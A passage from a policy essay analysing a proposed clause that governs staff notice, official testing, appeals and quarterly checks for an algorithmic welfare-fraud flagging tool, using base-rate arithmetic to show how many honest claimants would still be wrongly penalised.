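Under the wording that ACUS adopted in 2024, an agency could show staff a slide stating that the tool is "95% accurate", that it sometimes flags honest people and that it misses some fraud. These statements would be true and would cover capabilities, risks and limits, but staff would come away thinking that a flagged claimant is probably guilty. Paragraph 2 of the sample clause requires the share of flagged claimants who are actually guilty, which is 15 in 100.

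The test in paragraph 3 would keep out most people who can't judge a flag. Someone who guesses has about a 3% chance of getting at least seven right in both sets of ten, or 6% with a retake. But an official who judges 80% of cases correctly would fail nearly a quarter of the time on the first try, so the clause allows a retake, which raises the pass rate for such officials to about 95%.

Passing isn't enough to protect claimants, however. Suppose that officials who are right 80% of the time now examine all 5,850 flagged claims:

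| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 900 | 4,950 |
| Judged fraudulent by an official | 720 | 990 |
| Judged honest by an official | 180 | 3,960 |

Only 42% of the claimants the officials find against are guilty. Although every official has had the notice, passed the test and looked at other evidence, 990 honest people are about to lose their money. Officials who were right 90% of the time would still wrongly find against 495. As before, this happens because so many of the claims in the queue are honest.

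Much of the protection for honest claimants therefore comes from paragraph 5, although it has nothing to do with understanding the tool. If nine in ten honest claimants could clear up the mistake within two weeks, the number wrongly losing benefits would fall from 990 to 99. At an invented £100 a week, the agency would pay the 720 fraudulent claimants £144,000 while it waited. Stopping payments first would withhold £198,000 from the 990 honest ones. The agency may recover some of the money it paid to fraudulent claimants, but a family that missed the rent may already have lost its home.

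Suppose the fraud rate falls to 0.2%, so that only 3.5% of flags are correct. The notice would then overstate the share of correct flags by a factor of four. Officials are unlikely to see this from their own cases, but the quarterly check should detect it. In a sample of 100 flags, the specialist would expect about 15 frauds before the change and three or four after it. If the manager paused the tool whenever the sample contained eight or fewer frauds, a check would catch this change about 99% of the time and raise a false alarm about 2% of the time when nothing had changed.

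The clause does little about the 100 frauds the tool never flagged. To learn about those, the agency would need the much larger sample of unflagged claims discussed earlier. Until it has one, the agency should state in the notice that nobody knows how much fraud the tool misses.

An agency that hides its scores from staff, as DWP does, could still use most of the clause. It could give employees the notice and tell them that a tool selects some of their cases, without saying which ones.

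The clause would need rewriting for a tool like the one in Arkansas. Paragraph 4 relies on other evidence being available, but no document proves how many hours of home care a disabled person needs. For that kind of tool, the agency should have to give the person the full calculation in words they can follow, and an assessor who has met them should have the authority to change the result.
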